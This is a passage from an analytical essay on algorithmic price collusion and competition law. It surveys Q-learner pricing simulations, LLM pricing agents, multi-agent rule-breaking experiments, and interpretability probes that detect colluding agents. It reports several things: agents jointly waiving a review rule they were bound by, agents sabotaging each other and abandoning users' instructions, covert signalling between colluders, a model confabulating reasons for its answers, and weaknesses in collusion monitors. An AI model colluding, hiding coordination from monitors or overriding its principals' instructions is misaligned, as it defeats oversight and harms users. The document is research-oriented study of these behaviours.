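A firm that trains its pricing program in a simulator must then use it against a rival that was not part of the training. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained many pairs of Q-learners in a market like the one from 2020, then froze the policies and matched programs from different pairs. The profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.87 during training. It fell to about zero on average with the new partners and did not recover, no matter how long the frozen programs played.

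The cause was overfitting. Each program had learned details of its training partner that did not hold for other programs. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but respond to a price cut in very different ways. When a program from one pair competed against a program from the other, neither responded as the other's policy required, and the high price collapsed.

Calvano and colleagues saw something similar in 2020 when they matched their programs with new rivals and let them keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that further learning restores high prices, but they consider this relearning too slow for a real market.

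These results limit what an overseer can infer from a successful forced-cut test. A manager who understood why high prices last could explain the idea to a new competitor, or at least recognise it in the competitor's behaviour. The Q-learner has no such general understanding, and its policy works only with one particular rival.

Programs that saw only their own last price were better at keeping prices high with partners they had not trained with. In markets where they had learned to price high, they continued to do so, because their simpler policies left less room for overfitting. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that authorities should watch for firms coordinating the *design* of their algorithms. Such coordination would also be easier to fit into existing law, since it involves contact between people.

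### Price triggers and biased learning

Punishment and poor learning can each explain high prices. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both mechanisms in one simulated financial market, under different conditions.

Their Q-learners trade an asset whose true value they know. The more aggressively they trade on this knowledge, the more the price reveals it and the less they all earn. They collude by trading cautiously. Each sees only the asset's value and its last price, not the others' orders. Random orders from uninformed traders also move the price.

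When those random orders are small and prices respond only loosely to the asset's value, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously as long as the price stays near the level that cautious trading would produce. If it strays too far, they respond as if one of them had traded aggressively, and they all trade aggressively for a while. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

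When the random orders are large, a program can infer little from a price movement about what the other programs did, so the threat cannot work. The programs still earn more than they would under competition, through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trading has more variable results. A program that tries it and is unlucky stops using it, and so never corrects its low estimate of how profitable the strategy is. After good luck, the program keeps trading aggressively until the luck averages out. Because bad luck has the more lasting effect, the programs end up with cautious strategies.

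Dou and colleagues also found that reducing the noise increases collusion by price trigger but reduces collusion by biased learning. Making the programs more patient strengthens the price trigger and has little effect on the bias. Programs that forget old results faster become more biased and so earn more. An auditor with a simulator could change these settings and see which mechanism's pattern a program follows. On this test, the 2020 Q-learners seem to rely mostly on punishment, as the price trigger does, because their profit gain fell steadily as they became less patient, at least until the discount factor was very low.

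### Does learning itself exchange information?

None of these programs sends messages, but their prices may still carry information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that competent learners cannot always avoid exchanging such information.

Suppose shop A works out what it would have earned over the past year by charging the best single price throughout. If A actually earned more than that, its price changes must have tracked something useful about B, which is what they mean by valuable information. An outcome is "information-value-free" if no firm earns more than its best single price would have earned. A competent learner, in their sense, also leaves no pattern unexploited, so it could not have earned more by, for example, charging $9 every time it had charged $10.

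Hartline and colleagues prove that in some games such a learner, facing another from a broad class, never gets close to an information-value-free outcome, even though each learner sees only its own payoffs. They conclude that laws against every implicit exchange of information between algorithms would also forbid learning to compete well.

The proof shows that such games exist, but it doesn't show that every market is one. Hartline and colleagues cite work in which learners in some price-setting games reach the ordinary competitive equilibrium, which is information-value-free. Still, the result is a good reason not to equate useful information with contact. A shop that learns from its own sales has disclosed nothing to its rival, and *Suiker Unie* allows firms to adapt intelligently to each other. If drawing useful information from the market counted as contact, many competent pricing programs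 would be in contact with each other.

### How the learners score

The table compares a Q-learner that punishes undercutting with one that prices high because it never found out that undercutting pays.

| | Punishing learner | Poor learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Partly | No |
| **Commitment** | Habit only | Habit only |
| **Contact** | No | No |
| **Acceptance** | No | No |
| **Mutual dependence** | In behaviour only | No |

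The punishing learner is rated "partly" for aim because training favoured its high price for the effect on its rival, although the learner foresees nothing. Training did not favour the poor learner's high price for that reason. The punishing learner's price depends on its rival's price, but not on any understanding between them. Neither pair of learners has an agreement or a concerted practice, because there is no contact or assent.

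The difference still matters to a developer, because more exploration would correct the poor learner but not the punishing one. An auditor could tell them apart by making shop A's program experiment widely again after shop B's program stops learning. B would keep its learned policy in half of the runs, and in the other half the auditor would hold B's price at the high level whatever A did.

Suppose B's learned policy is the harsh scheme. In the first half of the runs, undercutting would be worth 68 and pricing high would be worth 100, so A's program would learn to go back to the high price. In the second half, undercutting would be worth 140, so it would learn to undercut. If B's learned policy is to price high regardless, undercutting would be worth 140 in both halves, and A's program would learn to undercut in both.

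A poor learner could still pass by luck if its rival happened to punish undercutting. So the auditor should also check the program's estimate for undercutting from before the new experiments. If A's program had learned that its rival punishes, that estimate should be close to 68. If the estimate is still at its starting value, the program had never learned what undercutting would cost.

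## Deals between language-model agents

Language-model agents can send and accept offers, unlike Q-learners, which therefore cannot make a deal with each other. But language-model agents also keep prices high when they cannot exchange messages, so when two of them do talk, their high prices may not result from what they said.

### High prices without messages

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. As mentioned earlier, one set of instructions stressed long-run profit and the other added that lower prices can increase the quantity sold. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. Nobody told the agents to coordinate or informed them that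 the competitor was also a program.

Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, the sellers together earned close to what a monopolist would. The language models needed no training in the market, whereas the Q-learners had needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices. These results came from GPT-4, now an old model, but a 2026 revision of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

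Fish and colleagues examined whether the agents kept their prices high because they feared a price war. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers then rewound each run to an early round and replaced one agent's plan with a sentence from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Implanting plans about undercutting lowered prices.

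So an agent's written plan influences its price. This is stronger evidence than the written reasons that Keppo and colleagues treated as only suggestive, but it doesn't quite show that the agent priced high because of how its rival would react. The implanted sentences mention a price war, but they also include advice against large price cuts, which an agent could simply follow. A cleaner test would be to implant a prediction without advice, such as "the other seller never responds to price cuts", and check whether the agent starts to undercut its rival.

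The price records suggest that the agents reacted to each other. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over several rounds, much like the Q-learners' price wars. The reaction was stronger under the instructions that led to higher prices. However, these records come from ordinary pricing, in which nobody forced an agent to cut its price.

### Markets that mix models

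Two copies of one model may charge the same price simply because they reason alike. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, therefore put different models in the same market. Each market had four sellers, running on cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the sellers could not exchange messages. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

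The profit gains in the table come from markets with four copies of one model. The last two columns give the share of undercuts that a seller answered by cutting its own price in the next round, in any market.

| | Opening price | Profit gain | Undercuts answered, rounds 2–30 | Undercuts answered, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 2.50 | 0.79 | 54% | 18% |
| **Gemini** | 3.00 | 0.72 | 51% | 22% |
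| **DeepSeek** | 2.74 (average) | 0.24 | 63% | 31% |
| **GPT** | 1.87 (average) | −0.15 | 23% | 30% |

Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in 220 cases each. These matches are correlation, since the sellers had no earlier moves to react to. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price settled at 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium. That price is so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half its competitive profit.

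In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted to around 3, so buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged. GPT's negative profit gain therefore doesn't mean that its sellers competed. The agents' notes almost never mentioned cooperation.

Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude responded to only about one undercut in five. This fits poorly with a reward-punishment scheme, because a rival could take some of their customers with little risk of retaliation. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged six cents less on average and earned more, and Gemini let the gap remain. But Lee counted any gap of a cent or more as an undercut and never forced a seller to make a large one, so these sellers might have punished a deeper cut.

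The same agents wrote notes as if they had an understanding. Some form of "cooperate" or "coordinate" appeared in 53% of Gemini's notes and 46% of Claude's. A court that read only the notes would find more mutual dependence than the prices show. Lee also points out that a court looking for a ringleader could pick the wrong firm, because Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with them.

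Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together reached 0.92, while markets with one seller of each model averaged 0.02.

Keppo and colleagues found other conditions that lower prices. With two patient sellers, prices were 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one seller had instructions to consider only current profit, and to 2% when a frozen Q-learner replaced one seller. Prices never settled with the Q-learner. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference to the price, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle on it.

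The number of sellers also affects prices, but less than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level with three, four and five sellers, but all three figures are measured against the competitive price for two sellers, about $1.47. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Against these, prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level, and the five-seller figure counts only the cheapest seller in the last round. Adding a third seller raised the average price from $1.80 to $2.00. Adding a fourth and a fifth lowered it, but not to the competitive level.

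### Agreed price floors

None of these high prices required agents to exchange promises, but some agents do so almost at once when they can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the first round, one agent with access to a private channel wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

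This exchange has a proposal and an acceptance, like the one imagined earlier between the two shops' agents. Dividing the market would be a second restriction of competition, in addition to the price floor.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, so the deal may have had very little effect. Anthropic does not say how much higher prices were with direct channels than without them, which an authority would need to know to measure the harm the deal caused.

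### Waiving a rule together

The most detailed experiments on what makes a deal last involve agents that check each other's work. In a task designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), two agents do this under a rule they cannot satisfy. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that agents came to break the rule together in 94% of runs across ten models.

In Cahyono's version, each agent tests a short computer program and records whether it has a bug. Each agent then sends the other two messages of at most 200 characters each, and accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, which is at least 2,000 characters long, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything.

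The reward, however, usually favors accepting a partner's work, because most of the work is correct. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on the agent's work is right. Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents accept.

"Collusion" is a harsh word for accepting summaries, because a rule that forces reviewers to reject good work is a bad one. Cahyono agrees that starting to accept them was a reasonable adaptation. The experiments examine what happens once the reason for accepting them is gone.

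Shi and colleagues distinguish two ways the collusion begins. Sometimes the agents explicitly agree to it, as when one Gemini agent proposed "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other cases, an agent privately relaxes the rule without any agent proposing it. In competition-law terms, the first case includes an acceptance, while the second is closer to parallel conduct.

To tell them apart, Shi and colleagues use an "agreement judge", which flags explicit agreements in the agents' messages. Cahyono applied the judge to the episode in which both agents first accepted, and classed every unflagged pair as private relaxation. That class may therefore include pairs that reached an understanding in an earlier episode or through hints. The judge flagged nine of 45 pairs: five running on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, four on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and none on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna.

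### When the reward stops

Cahyono let each pair play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the complete record, producing 45 histories, 15 for each model. Cahyono restarted each history many times with one thing changed, for a total of 1,325 runs. Comparing runs that share a history removes differences in how the collusion began. An auditor could use the same method on a pricing agent whose owner has kept its notes.

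Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may drop a goal once the condition for holding it fails. If the agents accepted each other's work only for the reward, they should have gone back to rejecting it when they learned the reward had stopped. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
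| **Reward stops, agents not told** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, agents told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **10-point penalty, no explanation** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **10-point penalty with audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Reward stops, both memories wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 episodes. The reward was therefore needed to start the collusion but not to keep it going. Some agents noticed that the reward had stopped and accepted anyway. One DeepSeek agent wrote in its private reasoning that the reward was no longer paid, but that it should still follow the protocol and would accept.

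Repeating the last verdict does not by itself explain why agents with a record of accepting kept accepting. Cahyono tested this by cutting each history off before the first episode in which both agents accepted, when most verdicts were still rejections, and changing the rule to allow summaries. In the next episode, 88 of 90 verdicts were acceptances, so agents with a record of rejecting could change at once when the rule changed.

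The persistence may depend on the task. Cahyono also had GPT-6-Luna pairs answer questions from a database. They kept colluding when the reward ended without notice, but once they were told it had ended, they colluded in only one of 25 episodes. This trial used just five histories.

Explicit deals were no easier to call off than private habits, even though the agents know that they made them. After the notice, the Gemini pairs with an explicit agreement colluded in all 23 of their episodes, and the other Gemini pairs in 48 of 50. Every DeepSeek pair colluded in every episode. Because these rates were so close to 100%, the experiment could not have shown that explicit deals were *harder* to call off.

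### What the agents' memory contributes

Cahyono ended the collusion in every history by wiping both agents' memories. Deleting only one part of the memory, either the past messages, the agents' private reflections or the reasons they had given for their verdicts, often did not end it.

GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended on the shared record. Its pairs never colluded without the old messages, and colluded in 26% of episodes without the reasons for past verdicts. DeepSeek's pairs kept colluding almost regardless of what was removed. Deleting the messages reduced Gemini's rate to 45%, but nearly all of the drop came from pairs that had not made an explicit agreement. Pairs with an explicit agreement still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, compared with 11 of 50 for the others. Cahyono suggests that the agents had restated their agreement elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

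In a smaller trial with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono stopped the reward and let the agents remember only their last five episodes. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and ended by the fourth episode, although the agents could still see recent episodes in which both had accepted. Pairs with a full memory still colluded in 72% of episodes. Remembering that accepting had once been rewarded apparently kept these agents colluding.

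Of the changes that did not alter the agents' memories, the most effective was removing the message limit, the problem underlying the rule. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases. This shows that the agents used the full evidence once they had it, but they may still have believed that a summary was good enough. Testing this would require restoring the limit and seeing whether the old behaviour returned.

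### A bond or a belief

If each agent accepted because it had a deal with the other, then replacing one should lead the other to stop accepting. Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped the memory of one agent in each pair, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. The newcomer never accepted, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

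The remaining agents did not know their partner had changed, so they might have thought the deal still stood. Cahyono therefore repeated the test with GPT-6-Luna and announced the replacement. The rate stayed at 73%, and none of the 146 reasons the remaining agents gave for their verdicts mentioned the new partner.

Two further trials with GPT-6-Luna tested for loyalty more directly. In one, an agent admitted that its work might be wrong and asked its partner to accept it because the agent had accepted the partner's work earlier. Colluding partners accepted wrong work in only two of 27 cases. In the other, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and said that the partner would lose 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". All 60 answers from colluding agents were honest.

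This looks much more like a belief each agent had learned than like a bond between two parties, such as the one in Gilbert's example, where Sue would have noticed that Jack had gone. Cahyono draws the same conclusion and describes the belief as the view that a summary is enough evidence.

The reward helps to explain why. The two shops are always tempted to undercut each other, so they need something such as a threat or a promise to keep prices high. In Cahyono's task, an agent earns its 10 points for a correct verdict whatever its partner does, so neither agent is tempted to betray the other and a promise would serve no purpose. The experiment shows that agents can keep up a joint practice without a bond, but it is poorly suited to detecting one.

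The partner did make some difference. Gemini agents accepted in every verdict alongside their old partner, but in only 56% alongside the newcomer. That could be reciprocity, or the newcomer's insistence on complete logs may have reminded them of the rule.

Anthropic describes a case that looks more like a bond. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and they usually began by sabotaging one another. In several runs, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 then agreed to hold a speed contest, and the losers let the winner keep the software, although this meant abandoning their own users' instructions. A belief about how to do the job would not by itself have made them give up. But they may have conceded because carrying on would have left the software unusable, which no user wanted. The runs would have properly tested the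 agreement only if a losing agent had had a good chance of winning through sabotage.

A learned belief is in some ways harder for an overseer to address than a deal. When Cahyono kept the reward in place after replacing one agent, GPT-6-Luna pairs went back to colluding within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with two of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model. If the same happened with prices, a shop that obeyed an order to cut off contact with its rival but kept its agent's notes might go on charging the agreed price.

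### Agreeing without acting

Agents can also make a deal and then not carry it out. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents say separately from what they do. The agents share a task, such as allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and are all meant to raise one joint score, but some may form a group that pursues its own goal.

To measure actions, the researchers compare the joint score under normal operation with the score when the group makes its own choices and everyone else behaves as usual. The group is collusive if

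normal score − score with the group's choices ≥ Δ

where Δ is a threshold that the auditor sets. Suppose a team normally scores 100, and two agents that take the easy jobs bring it down to 85. The pair counts as collusive for any threshold up to 15.

A pair that misunderstood the task could lower the score just as much, so this measure cannot show that the agents coordinated. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also have a language model read the agents' messages and judge whether they are colluding. But the messages can also be misleading. In one exchange that the researchers present as an example of collusion, an agent claims a job and suggests that its partner choose a different one, which reads like ordinary teamwork.

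Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models. Most showed some tendency to collude when two agents had a private channel, even without instructions to collude. They also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but then often chose actions that did not serve the plan. The researchers suggest that these agents may have coordinated badly, lacked a workable way to carry out the plan, or run into safeguards.

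Anthropic saw something similar in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy, betrayed one another at the same moment and lost much of their reward.

A deal that the agents never act on can still matter in law. An American court could find an agreement in the messages alone. In a European case about a concerted practice, an owner whose agent never acted on the deal would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption that the contact affected its conduct. To predict prices, a regulator should give more weight to what the agents did next than to the messages.

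### How the language-model agents score

The elements in the table are the same as for the Q-learners. For the agents that check each other's work, "aim" means accepting in order to get the partner to accept.

| | Pricing without messages | Pricing with agreed floors | Checking each other's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Likely in some models | Stated, not tested | Doubtful |
| **Commitment** | Weak, depends on notes and instructions | Not tested | Persistent, depends on memory |
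| **Contact** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Acceptance** | No | Yes | In 9 of 45 pairs |
| **Mutual dependence** | Uncertain | Not tested | Little |

The agents with price floors come closest to an agreement in the legal sense, but their messages are the only evidence. Anthropic's account does not show whether any agent would have priced differently if the others had not accepted.

Cahyono's method of restarting saved histories could answer this. When Cahyono tried it in a pricing market, new agents opened near the highest price in their instructions, so replacing a seller raised prices instead of restoring competition. An auditor could avoid this problem by controlling the rival's price.

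Suppose shop A's agent and shop B's agent agree on a floor of $10. The auditor saves the history and restarts A's agent from it many times, always keeping B's price at $10. In some runs the auditor deletes B's acceptance from A's record, and in others B's agent writes that it is withdrawing from the deal but has no plans to change its price. If A's agent holds its price in every version, it has probably learned that $10 is a good price for a book. If it undercuts B much more often when B's acceptance is missing or withdrawn, B's assent was one of its reasons for pricing high.

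## Looking for intentions inside the model

Restarting a saved history many times shows how an agent tends to behave when its rival withdraws from a deal, but not why it set a particular price on a particular day. To investigate that, a developer can also examine the model's activations at the time, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from these activations, such as whether a sentence is true. If shop A's agent is holding its price because shop B's agent accepted a deal, its activations should contain some trace of that plan before the price appears.

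### What an internal test would have to show

A probe can pick up a pattern that accompanies collusion without picking up an intention. Before treating the pattern as a functional intention, an auditor would need to know that:

- the pattern is readable before the act. Once A's agent has written down a price, a probe may simply be reading the price;
- changing the pattern changes the act as the intention would predict. Activations contain information that a model never uses, so an auditor who edits "hold at $10" into "undercut" should see the agent undercut, and not just produce nonsense;
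- the pattern differs from those for discussing the plan, having instructions to follow it, and refusing it. An agent that turns down an offer to fix prices must represent the offer too;
- the probe works on cases unlike its training examples. Otherwise it may have learned the wording of those examples.

An agreement also requires that A's agent have some state that represents B's acceptance and would have been different if B had refused, and that A's price depend on that state. Without this condition, two agents could meet all the others while separately planning the same thing.

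### Plans in a puzzle-solving program

A Q-learner's table cannot hold a plan, but many reinforcement learners use a neural network instead of a table. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in one such program, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps. Like the Q-learners, the program was model-free.

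In each of its three layers, the network stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from a square's numbers the direction from which the program would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The correct answers came from the program's moves in the rest of the game. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about the program's future moves.

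The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some games, the arrows first showed an obvious route that would not work, then a longer one that would. When the researchers made the program stand still for five steps before its first move, the arrows became more accurate.

A prediction is part of a plan only if it influences what happens. The owner's accountant, for example, may predict that shop A will keep its price high without having any influence on the price. To test for this influence, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the program could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the program took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct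 direction to the start of the long one.

The program walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer the researchers edited. It pushed the box the long way in 56% of attempts when they edited the first layer and 81% when they edited the third. Random patterns of similar strength worked about 30% of the time in most of these tests, perhaps because any disturbance can divert the program from the short route. In the box test on the third layer, random patterns worked only 4% of the time, so the 81% result is the most convincing.

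The conclusion about Q-learners therefore applies to programs that use tables, not to every program that learns by trial and error. A pricing program with a neural network might contain a plan to keep a rival's price high, even if its designers gave it no model of the market. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether such programs learn to plan in general. Sokoban is also easier to interpret than a market, because the whole board is visible and no rival reacts.

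### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, so it may not represent a word long before writing it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for representations of upcoming words while Claude wrote rhyming couplets. They used a method called circuit tracing, which Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. The researchers replaced parts of the model with components that behave similarly but have far fewer active elements. They could then trace which elements influenced which words, including the word that completed the rhyme.

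The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether these elements are intentions. He also considers "function vectors", patterns that form when a model sees a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and that make it carry on with the task. Following Bratman, Williams looks for five features. An intention:

- has the function of making the world match its content;
- can concern the distant future;
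- can be abstract, so that different actions would fulfil it;
- involves commitment;
- works together with other intentions as part of a larger plan.

Friedman and Duede report that Williams thinks both kinds of pattern plausibly have the first and third features. The patterns can also concern text at least ten tokens ahead, which is not far but suggests that longer plans are possible. Commitment and planning are more doubtful. A model that has selected "hat" as its rhyme often keeps "cat" as a candidate too, and "cat" still affects what it writes, whereas someone who had decided on "hat" would have stopped considering "cat".

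Friedman and Duede reply that sensible planners often keep a Plan B, which can shape how they carry out Plan A. A traveller might choose a route to the airport that passes a second railway station. A reward-punishment scheme has the same structure, with the low price as its Plan B. An active alternative is therefore weak evidence against commitment. An experimenter could learn more by ruling out "hat" halfway through some of the lines. If "cat" is a fallback, the model should switch to it in those lines and finish the others with "hat". If the model switches between the two words for no reason, Williams's doubt is justified.

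In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's episode *Iwan Williams*, Williams suggests that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether language models have intentions. An internal state may have some features of an intention and lack others, and saying which can be more informative than a yes or no.

### Can a model tell what it meant to say?

Courts ask defendants what they intended, and an auditor could ask an agent the same question. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether such answers depend on the model's internal states.

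The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as if it were Claude's answer, and asked whether Claude had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Claude usually said it was an accident. In other runs, they also added the activation pattern for "bread" to Claude's processing of the text before the inserted word. Claude was then more likely to accept "bread" as its own answer, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

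Adding the pattern after the inserted word did not have a similar effect. This helps rule out the possibility that the pattern simply made the model more likely to say yes to any question about bread. The timing suggests that Claude was checking "bread" against what it had been about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, though both are now old.

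These results give an auditor reason for caution, because Claude claimed an answer it had never given and gave a false explanation for it. In a related experiment, the researchers told Opus 4.1 that they might plant a "thought" in its activations. At the best settings, the model noticed and named the thought in only about 20% of trials, although it never reported one when they had planted nothing. The researchers call this ability highly unreliable.

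The experiment also does not test whether an intention leads to an action. The researchers chose the word, so the planted pattern changed only Claude's account of the answer. Likewise, a pricing agent's statement that it meant to match its rival could depend on a real internal state that did not affect the price.

### A detector for colluding groups

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to groups of agents. Its benchmark, NARCBench, begins with committees of four agents that discuss a decision in public and then vote between two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel to coordinate. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the colluders' activations from the honest members', then tried five ways of combining the agents'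 individual readings into one group score.

The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. With each of four open-weight models, at least one method scored 1.00 on committees from subject areas left out of the training.

They also tested the probes on two kinds of collusion absent from the training data. In one, a blackjack player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through innocent-looking table talk, using a code the two agents invented. The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00. A Claude Sonnet model that read the conversations, guided by examples of colluding committees, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games. The other set included tasks such as sabotaging a code review and talking up a stock, and the best averages ranged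 from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model.

A detector can have a good average score and still be of little practical use. When Rose and colleagues set the best method so that it could falsely accuse 1% of honest groups, it caught 38% of the colluding groups in the second set. That set contained at most 36 honest runs, so the 1% rate is a rough estimate.

In all these runs, the colluders had been told to collude. Rose and colleagues therefore also tried the detector on the earlier task in which two agents check each other's work under a rule they cannot satisfy, and nobody tells them to break it. At least one agent broke the rule in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five detection methods rely entirely on the probe's score for how much each agent resembles a colluder, and they did no better than guessing. The other two, which use the agents' full activations, scored 0.64 and 0.73, so they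 probably detected something other than the state the probe had learned to recognise in the committees.

The failure may be due as much to the task as to the probe. Cahyono's experiments suggest that agents in this task come to believe that a short summary is enough evidence. An agent that believes this is not deceiving anyone, so a probe trained on secret saboteurs would have nothing to detect. Rose and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

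Their definition of collusion requires only that harmful acts follow communication, so it does not settle the question either. They wanted to require that the communication *caused* the acts, but showing this needs reruns with the messages removed.

### Told to collude, or decided to

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) noticed a gap in this evidence. Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instructions, whether or not the agent had decided to follow them.

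They reused the NARCBench committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, most of them running on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. They also added several groups that resemble colluders in one respect:

- refusers, which received the same secret instructions and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along;
- honest coordinators, which had a private channel and extra instructions with an honest purpose;
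- agents with an open preference for the option that the colluders were pushing.

The NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. It did little better at distinguishing colluders from honest coordinators, with an AUROC of 0.60. Another published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman had to rebuild because its code was not public, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents.

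Competition law distinguishes between receiving an invitation to collude and accepting it. A detector that flags refusers as often as colluders does not make that distinction. In *Eturas*, it would have flagged any travel agency that objected to the discount cap along with those that accepted it.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe with all the lookalike groups among its honest examples. The new probe seemed to solve the problem. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly and gave low scores to honest coordinators and to agents with an open preference. It caught 86% of attempts before the vote with 1% false alarms, compared with 6% for the NARCBench method.

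They tested the probe again on the same messages after deleting the secret instructions and private conversation from the text the model was processing. The AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had mostly been detecting the instructions and the sentence about refusing. In three repetitions with other models or another task, the score fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so some of the signal came from elsewhere. The probe also flagged 59% of cases in which agents were told to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target.

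An auditor who has the logs hardly needs a probe to find out what the agent was told, because the instructions are in the logs. Such a probe is more useful when the overseer cannot see the instructions, for example because an outsider put one in a web page the agent read.

The timing of the reading caused another problem. Mohsin and Rahman point out that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option then reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without looking inside the model, although the same rule detects nothing before the vote.

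### Finding the decision

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents identical instructions to collude, ending with a sentence that left the choice to the agents. Some joined and some refused. A probe trained to tell these two groups apart cannot rely on the instructions, because both received the same ones. This decision probe scored 0.98 on new scenarios. It scored 0.93 against the original refusers, and still scored 0.73 after the researchers deleted the instructions.

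This is the best evidence in either study that a probe can detect something like acceptance, but the signal is weak. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best version caught 45% of attempts. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 groups of agents and ten of them collude. The probe would flag four or five of those ten, along with about 100 innocent groups. With a stricter threshold and a 0.1% false alarm rate, it would flag two or three colluding groups and about ten innocent ones. The regulator could use such a result to decide where to look next, but not to prove a case. The probe's worst mistakes were flagging honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects any private agreement.

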